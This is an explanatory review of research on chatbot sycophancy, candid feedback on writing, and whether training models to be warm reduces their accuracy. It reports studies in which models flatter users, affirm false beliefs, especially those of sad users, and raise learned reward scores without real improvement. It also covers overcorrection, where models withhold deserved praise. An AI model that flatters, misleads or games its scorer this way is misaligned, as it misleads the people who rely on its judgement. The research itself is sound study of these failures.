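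Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve the feedback by training models instead of rewording the request. Their method worked as follows:

1. They used Rashkin and colleagues' human ratings to train three scoring models. One predicted whether feedback addressed the story's biggest problem, another whether it was specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story.
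2. A small chatbot wrote eight pieces of feedback on each story, and each piece received the average of the three scores.
3. Training made the chatbot more likely to write feedback like the pieces that beat the group's average, and less likely to write feedback like the rest.

Five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing then rated feedback from four systems on a scale of 1 to 5.

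| System | Addresses the biggest problem | Would improve the story | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma 2, before training | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2, trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2, trained only to improve the story | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Training on all three scores barely changed how well people thought the feedback addressed the biggest problem, although the scoring model had recorded a large improvement. The chatbot had probably learned to raise its scores in ways that readers didn't notice or value. Training only for useful suggestions worked better, even for finding the biggest problem. The raters agreed only weakly, and the training didn't check whether the feedback was true to the text. Stahl and colleagues also left out Rashkin's question about whether praise was appropriate, so their training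 did not directly teach the model when a good story needed no changes.

A simple instruction can help if it gives the model something to check. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed scientific papers containing 145 planted errors and at first found only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the work roughly doubled the number they found. A broader request for an expert review had mixed results in *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026). It made a Gemma model give more high-level criticism with supporting reasons than human reviewers did, but less guidance on what to revise. On the study's measure of this guidance, the human reviewers scored 0.44, the model 0.36 with an ordinary prompt, and 0.31 with the expert prompt.

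### When there is no agreed answer

Judging a business idea can require facts that the pitch leaves out. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) gives the example of a fundamentally flawed pitch that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at 9.9 and Claude 4.5 Opus at 9.3, mostly for its professional presentation and confident figures. The researchers then had the models retrieve relevant knowledge before scoring, which brought up a 2021 Chinese policy banning for-profit school tutoring. Claude's score dropped to 6.5, and its assessment now flagged contradictory revenue figures. A harsher tone wouldn't have supplied the missing law, and a second opinion from the other chatbot wouldn't have helped, since both had made the same mistake. A single example can't show how common such mistakes are.

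Chatbots' taste in fiction can also differ from people's. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found stories by people and by AI largely indistinguishable in quality, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories and gave every one a perfect score on several qualities, including originality. A writer who lets a chatbot polish a chapter and then asks it for a brutal verdict may get a better score simply because the chapter now reads more like AI writing.

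Accuracy is hard to define here because experts disagree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas and found that agreement on the detailed scores was often close to zero. AI judges tailored to one expert matched that expert better than a judge built on the average did. A founder may therefore learn more by asking what a particular kind of investor would object to than by asking whether the idea is good.

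Experts on fiction agree only somewhat more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gathers figures from earlier research in which experts gave stories a pass or a fail on points of craft. The experts' agreement, on the kappa scale used earlier for the two schoolteachers, was 0.39 for pacing, 0.31 for character and 0.27 for exposition, a story's background information. The novelist's four pages of family history are exposition, and two good editors could disagree about whether to cut them. If a chatbot recommends cutting them and her editor would keep them, that alone doesn't mean the chatbot is wrong, however bluntly it says so.

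## Do people prefer the candid chatbot once they have used it?

Someone can sincerely ask for frank criticism and still dislike getting it. Several research teams have had people talk to more and less agreeable chatbots, then rate the conversation or pick a favourite. In conversations about opinions and personal problems, people mostly preferred the more agreeable chatbot, but they didn't want more flattery than ordinary chatbots give. Very little of this research involved criticism of work that people cared about.

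### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed a survey that asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to imagine they were instructing an AI model how to behave. People answered in their own words, and their answers averaged 40 words. Truthfulness was the quality named most often, by 49% of people. Friendliness and related qualities, such as kindness and patience, came second at 23%, and 22% asked for politeness.

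Most of the half who may seem to have asked for candour wanted the model to get its facts right. Some wanted it to cite sources or present all sides, and many asked it to admit when it didn't know something. A chatbot could do all of this and still overpraise a user's writing. The survey question didn't mention feedback on anyone's work.

A much smaller group of 38 people opposed restrictions on what a model may say. A recurring theme among them was wanting the truth even if it hurts, which was the closest thing to a request for brutal feedback. But some of those who asked for politeness specifically wanted no harsh language. People also disagreed about warmth, with one wanting the model to validate their feelings and another asking it not to be too friendly.

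These percentages are approximate, because two people sorting the same answers into categories agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also treat the answers as first thoughts rather than considered positions. Still, none of the answers requires choosing between truth and kindness.

### How people rated a chatbot that argued back

Naveed and Fain tested how people rate a more independent chatbot after using it. They randomly assigned each of 200 Americans one of the four styles of GPT-5.4-mini described earlier. Participants discussed three proposals with the chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated, on five-point scales, how respectfully it had treated their viewpoint, how satisfied they were with the conversation, and how much they trusted its information and reasoning.

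| Rating | Average for the objective style | Adjusted gap from the default style | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | −0.78 | −1.03 to −0.53 |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | −0.64 | −0.90 to −0.39 |
| Trust | 3.73 | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

The objective style's average ratings were all above the midpoint of 3, but people liked the default style more. They liked the default about as much as the two styles with instructions to flatter, so the extra flattery didn't make people like the chatbot more.

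Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective style and 3.6% with the default, although the evidence for an overall difference between the styles is borderline. Losing confidence is a reasonable response to a good counterargument, but few people enjoy it.

The ratings don't show that people preferred false answers, because the three proposals have no agreed right answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests without human users. Each participant used only one style, so nobody rejected the objective chatbot after comparing it with a more agreeable one.

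### Disagreement or tone?

The instructions for the objective style called for more pushback and less praise, so it differed from the default in both verdict and tone. A participant may have rated it lower because it disagreed with her about plastics or because it sounded curt. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

If people mainly dislike the curt tone, the novelist with the slow opening will probably accept a chatbot's advice that the family history should come later, as long as it is put kindly. Kinder wording will help much less if people mainly dislike being disagreed with.

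In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied a chatbot's tone and its agreement with the user separately. Their 224 participants used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. People found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it adapted its position, but the neutral chatbot seemed more authentic and gained trust when it did so. This may be because people were less likely to recognise agreement as flattery when it came without compliments.

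If people tell a chatbot to drop the compliments and it becomes colder but still agrees with them, they may trust it more than before, with less reason to. Sun and Wang warn that a neutral, agreeable chatbot could manipulate people into trusting it more than its abilities justify.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political topics by Rathje and colleagues. People enjoyed talking to sycophantic chatbots mainly because of the validation, while one-sided facts were the main reason their attitudes became more extreme. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A person who wants an objective opinion may therefore mistake agreement for objectivity, at least in politics.

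### Choosing between three chatbots

Ratings of a single chatbot can't show what people would choose if they had an alternative. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each person then had a short conversation, of three turns, with each of three versions of GPT-4o, which they knew only as Models A, B and C:

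- The *sycophantic* version affirmed the user's views and reasoning.
- The *neutral* version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
- The *challenging* version questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments.

When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. This preference held across topics and didn't depend on which version people tried first. The study's test statistic implies that the rest split fairly evenly between the other two versions, so at least one in five of all participants chose the challenging one.

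People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. So most people seem to have picked the chatbot they most enjoyed talking to, though the question encouraged this by asking whom they would "continue talking to". They might have answered differently if asked whose advice they would follow.

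All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so rudeness is a less likely explanation than in Naveed and Fain's study. But tone could still have played a part. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second processing step to remove validating or affirming language from the neutral version's replies, and they primed the challenging version with a hidden message asking it to point out flaws and contradictions. Either step could have made that version's replies colder.

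None of the three versions was candid in the sense used here, either. The sycophantic version tended to agree and the challenging version tended to object, whatever the merits of the user's view, and the neutral version avoided taking sides. The result shows that most people prefer affirmation to automatic opposition or deliberate neutrality. A fair and friendly critic would have been much stronger competition for the sycophantic version.

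### When extra flattery stops working

People may like an agreeable chatbot without wanting it to become even more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decision tasks, of which each person did ten. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and an investment fund, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Each task went as follows:

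1. Participants read about the decision and said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger a little or a lot.
2. They either went straight to the decision or first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The ordinary version had instructions to be friendly and concise. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.
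3. They made their final decision. Those who had talked to a chatbot rated how useful and enjoyable the conversation was, from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again.

Participants found the more sycophantic version only slightly worse. They rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could easily be due to chance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising the usefulness rating by 0.18 points.

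The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 54 other models, all of them favoured the user's side, though about two thirds did so less than the ordinary version did. The experiment compared a typical amount of flattery with a larger amount, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a candid chatbot to either. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as users want. That fits Naveed and Fain's finding that people liked the default style as much as the flattering ones.

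The effect on decisions was more surprising. Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether a chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings further apart. On each task, "leaning up" means leaning towards the higher choice, such as sending the stranger more money, and the change in the gap is

change in gap = (shift among people leaning up) − (shift among people leaning down)

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no conversation, and people who leaned down chose 0.103 higher. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

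The likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered, even while it favoured their side. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of arguments supporting the user's side predicted the effect on decisions better than the amount of flattery did. This suggests that a critic can be friendly with little harm, as long as it includes the opposing arguments.

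The gap barely narrowed with the more sycophantic version. People who used it seem to have improved their answers less than users of the ordinary version, yet they became more certain of them. A person's confidence after a conversation is therefore a poor measure of how much it helped.

Much cruder flattery can make people stop relying on a chatbot. In another online experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half had help from ordinary ChatGPT and half from a version designed to agree with whatever they guessed. They had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering version.

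Even people who kept following the flattering chatbot often didn't believe it. Of the 16 who did so without ever learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate. But the flattery was heavily exaggerated, and many participants realised they were using an unusual version. Insincere agreement is also easier to recognise when someone has guessed a date than when they have written a poem.

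### How the results fit together

The three larger studies compared different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| Study | Subject | Versions compared | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Objective and default | Default, by 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 5 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Sycophantic, chosen by 54.6% |
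| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decision tasks | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Ordinary, by less than 0.1 points out of 5 |

Together, the studies suggest that people's approval rises as a chatbot goes from argumentative to agreeable, levels off once it is about as agreeable as today's ordinary chatbots, and may fall if the flattery becomes obvious. This is a rough picture, because the studies used different models and tasks. Only Naveed and Fain covered most of the range in one experiment, and they found that approval levelled off but did not fall.

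The purpose of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who describes a painful situation can benefit from feeling understood, whatever they decide to do. Someone estimating a tax bill gains very little from encouragement if the total is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were more eager to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less eager on moral ones. A request for feedback can resemble either conversation. The novelist must decide by Friday whether to send her chapter to an agent, while a beginner sharing a first story may mostly want a kind reader.

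People also gave all of these ratings within minutes of the conversation. Disagreement is unpleasant immediately, but its benefits may take months to appear. The novelist might resent being told to move the family history but feel grateful later when an agent asks to see the rest of the book. She might also find out that the advice was bad. Ratings given so early miss both outcomes, and a company that adjusts its chatbot to raise them could make it less useful without noticing.

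These averages may not reflect the views of people who ask for harsh criticism. Many of them may be among the one in five or more who chose the challenging chatbot, but none of these studies specifically recruited such people, or let participants request a style and then gave it to them. Someone who has asked for blunt criticism knows why the chatbot is objecting, whereas a participant who meets the objective style without warning may think it is being difficult. People who request candour could therefore like it more than these averages suggest, though that is a guess.

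Wanting candour may not protect people from flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants what they saw as the drawbacks of AI. The ordinary chatbot influenced the decisions of those who named flattery or sycophancy about as much as it influenced everyone else's. Its influence was mostly helpful in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence about whether wary people resist bad advice. The MIT project that LaMontagne describes should provide better evidence. Its researchers are varying flattering language and biased answers separately, and measuring users' confidence and their ability to recognise sycophancy. They suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from encouragement while an experienced manager might trust a plainer style more, but the experiment is still under way.

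### Feedback on people's own writing

Only one of these experiments tested feedback on something participants had written. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people each wrote two emails. One was to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than the customer had ordered, and the other was a complaint to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote the first drafts without help, then consulted their assigned style of chatbot at least twice. The chatbot could comment on the emails, but participants had to make any changes themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, then scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which style each person had used.

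| Style | Average improvement | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Default | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 0.24 | 8.8 |

After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain estimated that the objective style produced final emails 0.03 points better than the default. The confidence interval runs from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better, so candid feedback probably made no large difference in either direction. People who received it expanded their emails more than those who used the soft-sycophantic style, but the extra writing did not detectably improve their scores.

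This is weak evidence that candour doesn't help writers. A short email with a list of required points leaves few serious faults to find, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference. A novel can have a structural problem that makes most readers give up on it, and a flattering chatbot might never mention it. The scores also came from a language model, which may have missed improvements that a real customer service department would notice.

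The email study can't show whether people enjoy candid feedback on their writing either, because Naveed and Fain's ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust come from the policy discussions. The email writers also had little reason to feel hurt, since they were earning $6.67 for a session of about 20 minutes and complaining about headphones they had never ordered. A novelist who has spent years on a book has much more to gain from an accurate verdict, but it may also hurt her more, so she could value candour more or less than they would.

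## Does making a chatbot warmer make it less truthful?

Training a chatbot to sound kinder can also change what it tells people. Sparing the novelist's feelings by giving her the same verdict in kinder words may therefore be harder for a chatbot than it sounds.

The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an article in *Nature*. The three University of Oxford researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared their answers with those of the originals. Two of the researchers also worked on the study in which people chose between versions of GPT-4o.

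### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues picked 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, with equal shares of factual questions, creative requests, technical problems, requests for advice, refusals and everything else. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in the voice of the user's closest friend, with empathy, reassurance, contractions and plenty of "we", while keeping every fact and changing only the style. The instructions appear in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

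They used the new replies to train Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o by supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the example replies. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an old and small language model, to calculate whether a reply was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

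The instructions for GPT-4o also included validating users' feelings, so the models learned some validation along with the friendly wording. The experiment can't separate their effects.

### More wrong answers

If the models had learned only a style, their answers would have stayed as accurate as before. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their accuracy with 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

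The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. When a user said they thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina and asked whether he had, an original model replied that he died in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and suggested that declassified documents supported the claim. The researchers' summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's website gives a more dangerous example, in which a warm model said that coughing could sometimes bring relief during a heart attack.

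Published accounts of the study disagree about the size of the effect. The *Nature* abstract and the University of Oxford's news story give error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. But *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026), the researchers' press release, reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" and chatbots up to 30% less accurate. If a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, 30% more mistakes would mean 26 wrong answers, 30% lower accuracy would mean 44, and an error rate 30 percentage points higher would mean 50. The average rise of 7.43 points would mean about 27.

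The abstract's range is higher than the averages for all four tests, so it probably describes the worst-affected models and conditions. The press release's "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" doesn't fit the averages either, because the average relative rise in errors was 60.3%. This rise was largest on tests where the original models made few mistakes.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two to each question, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a remark that the user was feeling down. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the originals' in each case. The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between the figures mean little.

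| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark about high or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

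Most of the effect of users' emotions came from sadness, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were therefore least reliable with sad users, who most needed a kind reply.

### Was warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth, such as general damage from retraining, could explain the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

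In the most important check, the researchers retrained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, concise and free of emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. In 79% of the conditions tested, the cold version made significantly fewer errors than the warm one. The researchers acknowledge that cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, but the comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the warm versions' extra errors in these three models. The results also give little support to the idea that making a chatbot colder makes it more accurate, since Llama-70b improved but the error rates of Qwen-32b and GPT-4o barely changed.

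Using a system prompt to tell a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect on accuracy than retraining it to be warm. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the conclusion. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues retrained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues used.

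| Model | Replies | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unchanged | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| | Warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unchanged | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| | Warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unchanged | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| | Warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

The models lost about 6 points on average either way. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual questions. That is a serious objection to Ibrahim and colleagues' result for Llama-8b, which is the same size and had no cold version. The objection is weaker for their three larger models, because the cold versions of those models were trained on the same conversations and lost little or nothing.

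The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, which leave more room for a model to hedge or go along with the user. On TriviaQA, where both teams asked for free-text answers, the warm version did worse than the unchanged one in two of the three models.

Shi and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence that warmth needn't reduce factual accuracy much. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version of each model was warm throughout. The other was direct for maths and logic, professional for medicine, firm when a user sought agreement, and warm for emotional support. The uniformly warm models scored within 3 points of the originals on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

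But the warm models did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Uniform warmth lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With matched tones, the scores fell by 8, rose by 20 and fell by 6. The warm models apparently kept their knowledge but contradicted it more under pressure, which fits the *Nature* article better than the title of Shi and colleagues' paper. A trial that used reinforcement learning to reward empathy also weakened both factual recall and honesty, though it involved only one model and one training run.

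### Why comfort and error might go together

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that language models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth when comforting someone. A friend who writes "I'm so sorry, that agent was an idiot" is warm but probably inaccurate. A model trained to imitate the warmth may pick up the inaccuracy too, even if every reply in the new training examples is correct. The other explanation is that human raters reward warm replies over correct ones during preference training, so the model learns to favour harmony over accuracy when they conflict.

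Ibrahim and colleagues found that training these models for warmth increased their errors. They didn't test either explanation, and both remain conjecture. They used no ratings to make the models warmer, but the models had already been through their developers' training, which usually includes a preference stage. The habit could have come from that stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using the copies that developers had published from each stage of training. One test measures social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting their assumptions. The models scored between 41% and 53% on this test before training on example conversations, and between 75% and 84% afterwards. Preference training then changed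 the scores by at most 4 points, and not always upwards. Across all three tests, it increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

That weakens the ratings explanation, at least for small models. Shapira and colleagues' calculations show that preference training can amplify flattery, but it mostly added little to the flattery already present in these models. The finding doesn't establish the other explanation, because Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy, not the effect of warmth on accuracy. It does suggest that flattery can come from the example conversations developers choose. Ibrahim and colleagues also used example conversations to make their models warmer.

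If the training examples are the cause, better ones might help. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach would work.

### Friendly wording with a steady position

A system prompt can partly separate friendliness from agreement. Naveed and Fain couldn't distinguish the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone, but Sun and Wang could, because they varied compliments and agreement separately. They used four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that discussed self-driving cars and drew on the same information. Two versions argued for whichever side the user favoured, while the other two kept giving both advantages and drawbacks.

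Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7, and gave their opinion of self-driving cars before and after the conversation. The percentages are the share of participants with a clear opinion who kept it or held it more strongly afterwards.

| Version | Authenticity | Opinion held or hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Complimentary, agreeing | 3.55 | 67.9% |
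| Neutral, balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% |
| Neutral, agreeing | 4.09 | 72.9% |

The friendly chatbot that gave both sides seemed about as authentic as the neutral one that agreed with users. Several people who used the friendly one said they liked having their view acknowledged and then challenged. One was pleased that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". But 26 people were sceptical of the version that complimented and agreed with them, and one compared it to a yes-man.

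One man who used the neutral, agreeing version concluded that it agreed with him because he was making good points. That version also had the highest share of people whose opinions stayed the same or grew stronger, but Sun and Wang treat that comparison as exploratory and found no significant overall change in attitudes.

People felt more irritated and more inclined to look for flaws when the chatbot kept giving both sides (2.75) than when it agreed with them (2.09), and compliments made no significant difference to this. The novelist might therefore resent a kindly worded objection nearly as much as a plain one. But participants rated the complimentary versions only slightly higher than the neutral ones for friendliness and similar qualities (4.97 out of 7, compared with 4.81). A stronger contrast in tone might have had more effect.

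The experiment shows that a chatbot can pay compliments without taking the user's side. It doesn't show that such a chatbot is accurate, because Sun and Wang didn't check whether its answers were correct, and giving both sides of a debate is easier than telling someone that their chapter fails. In their complimentary prompt, they even suggested the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which compliments users but also tells them they are correct.

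Shi and colleagues measured accuracy as they varied the prompt. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its best score on that test and lost almost no accuracy in maths. However, even with the best of their eight prompts, it sided with the user in 89% of cases on a test of sycophancy.

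### Separating warmth from agreement inside a model

Some researchers try to separate the two by intervening in the model directly. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many warm replies and many cold ones, then subtract the cold average from the warm average to get a "direction" for warmth. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes, called steering, should make the reply warmer. The same method gives a direction for sycophancy.

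If the two directions overlap, steering towards warmth also steers towards sycophancy. The standard remedy is to remove the shared part:

new warmth direction = w − ((w · s) / (s · s)) × s

Here w is the warmth direction, s is the sycophancy direction, and w · s measures how much they point the same way. If they were unrelated, w · s would be zero and there would be nothing to remove.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports considerable overlap between the directions for warmth and sycophancy, even though the replies used to find the warmth direction all had to be correct and have the same substance. Removing the shared part helped less than the formula suggests. Steering away from sycophancy still made the replies less warm, and it was difficult to get high warmth with low sycophancy, the combination a writer would want. Low warmth and high sycophancy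 were also close together within the model, so a cold reply may still be sycophantic.

Steering a model against sycophancy can also make it agree less in general. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering cut a model's agreement with the two opposing sides of one group of opinions by 92% and 75%. It also made the model 20% less likely to agree with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round. A model changed this way might review fiction somewhat like the harsh critic who condemns good and bad drafts alike.

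Prompts cause a similar problem in current models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but seldom cold, and seven of them withheld deserved recognition in at most 5.5% of the conversations designed to test for it. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made seven of the eight withhold deserved recognition significantly more often. About half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two.

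Making a chatbot warmer therefore doesn't always make it less truthful. Shi and colleagues' models could be warm with little loss of factual accuracy, and Sun and Wang's chatbot could be friendly without taking sides. But none of the methods covered here reliably produces warmth, accuracy and resistance to pressure together.

### From quiz questions to poems

The five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and companies may use more elaborate training than the study did, so the results can't show how much, if at all, the friendly personality settings in today's products reduce accuracy. The main tests also used questions with right answers. Researchers can't calculate a similar error rate for feedback on poems, because good editors disagree about which judgements are wrong. The closest evidence concerns personal advice, where Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that the warm models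 affirmed users when they shouldn't have.

The results for sadness and false beliefs are probably the most relevant to creative work. A writer may well tell a chatbot, "I've been miserable since the last rejection, but I think the opening finally works." This combines sadness with a possibly false belief, and the warm models handled both badly. It is a reasonable guess that they would also overpraise the opening, because in Sharma and colleagues' feedback test, models' comments on poems and arguments changed with what the user said about them.

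Feedback on creative work also contains factual claims. A chatbot may tell a poet that a line has ten syllables, or the novelist that the sisters appear on page two when they appear on page five. The *Nature* results give writers a reason to check such claims more carefully when the chatbot is very friendly, which they can do without deciding whether the work is good.

Rashkin and colleagues' damaged stories would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give the warm, original and cold versions of a model the same stories, some with a sentence missing, and count how often each version detected the omission. They could then add a line saying that the user wrote the story and has had a terrible week. The test would not cover questions of taste, but it would show whether a warm model misses a known fault.

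## When does relying on a chatbot's approval become a harm?

A writer who has had a terrible week may not mind that a warm chatbot missed a fault in his story, because it also kept him company. But the same writer might move to a city where he knows nobody and start showing a chatbot every draft he writes. It would answer at any hour, nearly always with compliments. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, quotes the Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng on what people hear when they use AI to edit their work: "Wow, your code or your writing is amazing."

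Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or approval so heavily that it displaces other people, one's own judgement or ordinary life. What the chatbot has replaced is a better sign of this than the number of drafts a writer shows it. Some professionals consult an editor every day without relying on them emotionally, while a few kind words might be all that keeps a lonely beginner writing.

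### Four signs to look for

Someone who knows the writer, or the writer himself, could look for four changes.

| Sign | Probably harmless | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring decisions to the chatbot | He weighs its advice to cut a scene and sometimes keeps the scene | He won't submit a story anywhere until it tells him the story is ready |
| Avoiding other people, or finding them disappointing | He uses it between meetings of a writing group | He leaves the group because the members are slower and less kind than the chatbot |
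| Returning for reassurance without new work | He pastes in a revised ending | He pastes in the same ending for the fifth time that evening |
| Distress when the chatbot withholds approval | A poor verdict spoils his evening | He can't write or sleep until he has coaxed a kinder verdict out of it |

Any one of these signs can mislead. The writer sees few people, but that was true before he started using the chatbot, so his isolation alone isn't evidence that the chatbot is harming him. Turning down an invitation from a colleague who also writes would be better evidence. He may defer to the chatbot on commas because it uses them better than he does. He may paste in the same ending twice to check whether the verdict changes, which is a sensible test. He may be upset by criticism, but so are most people who care about their work.

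Several signs that last for weeks and involve harm he would recognise himself are much harder to explain away. If he has finished six stories, submitted none and stopped answering his sister's calls, the chatbot's approval is probably harming him even if he enjoys it.

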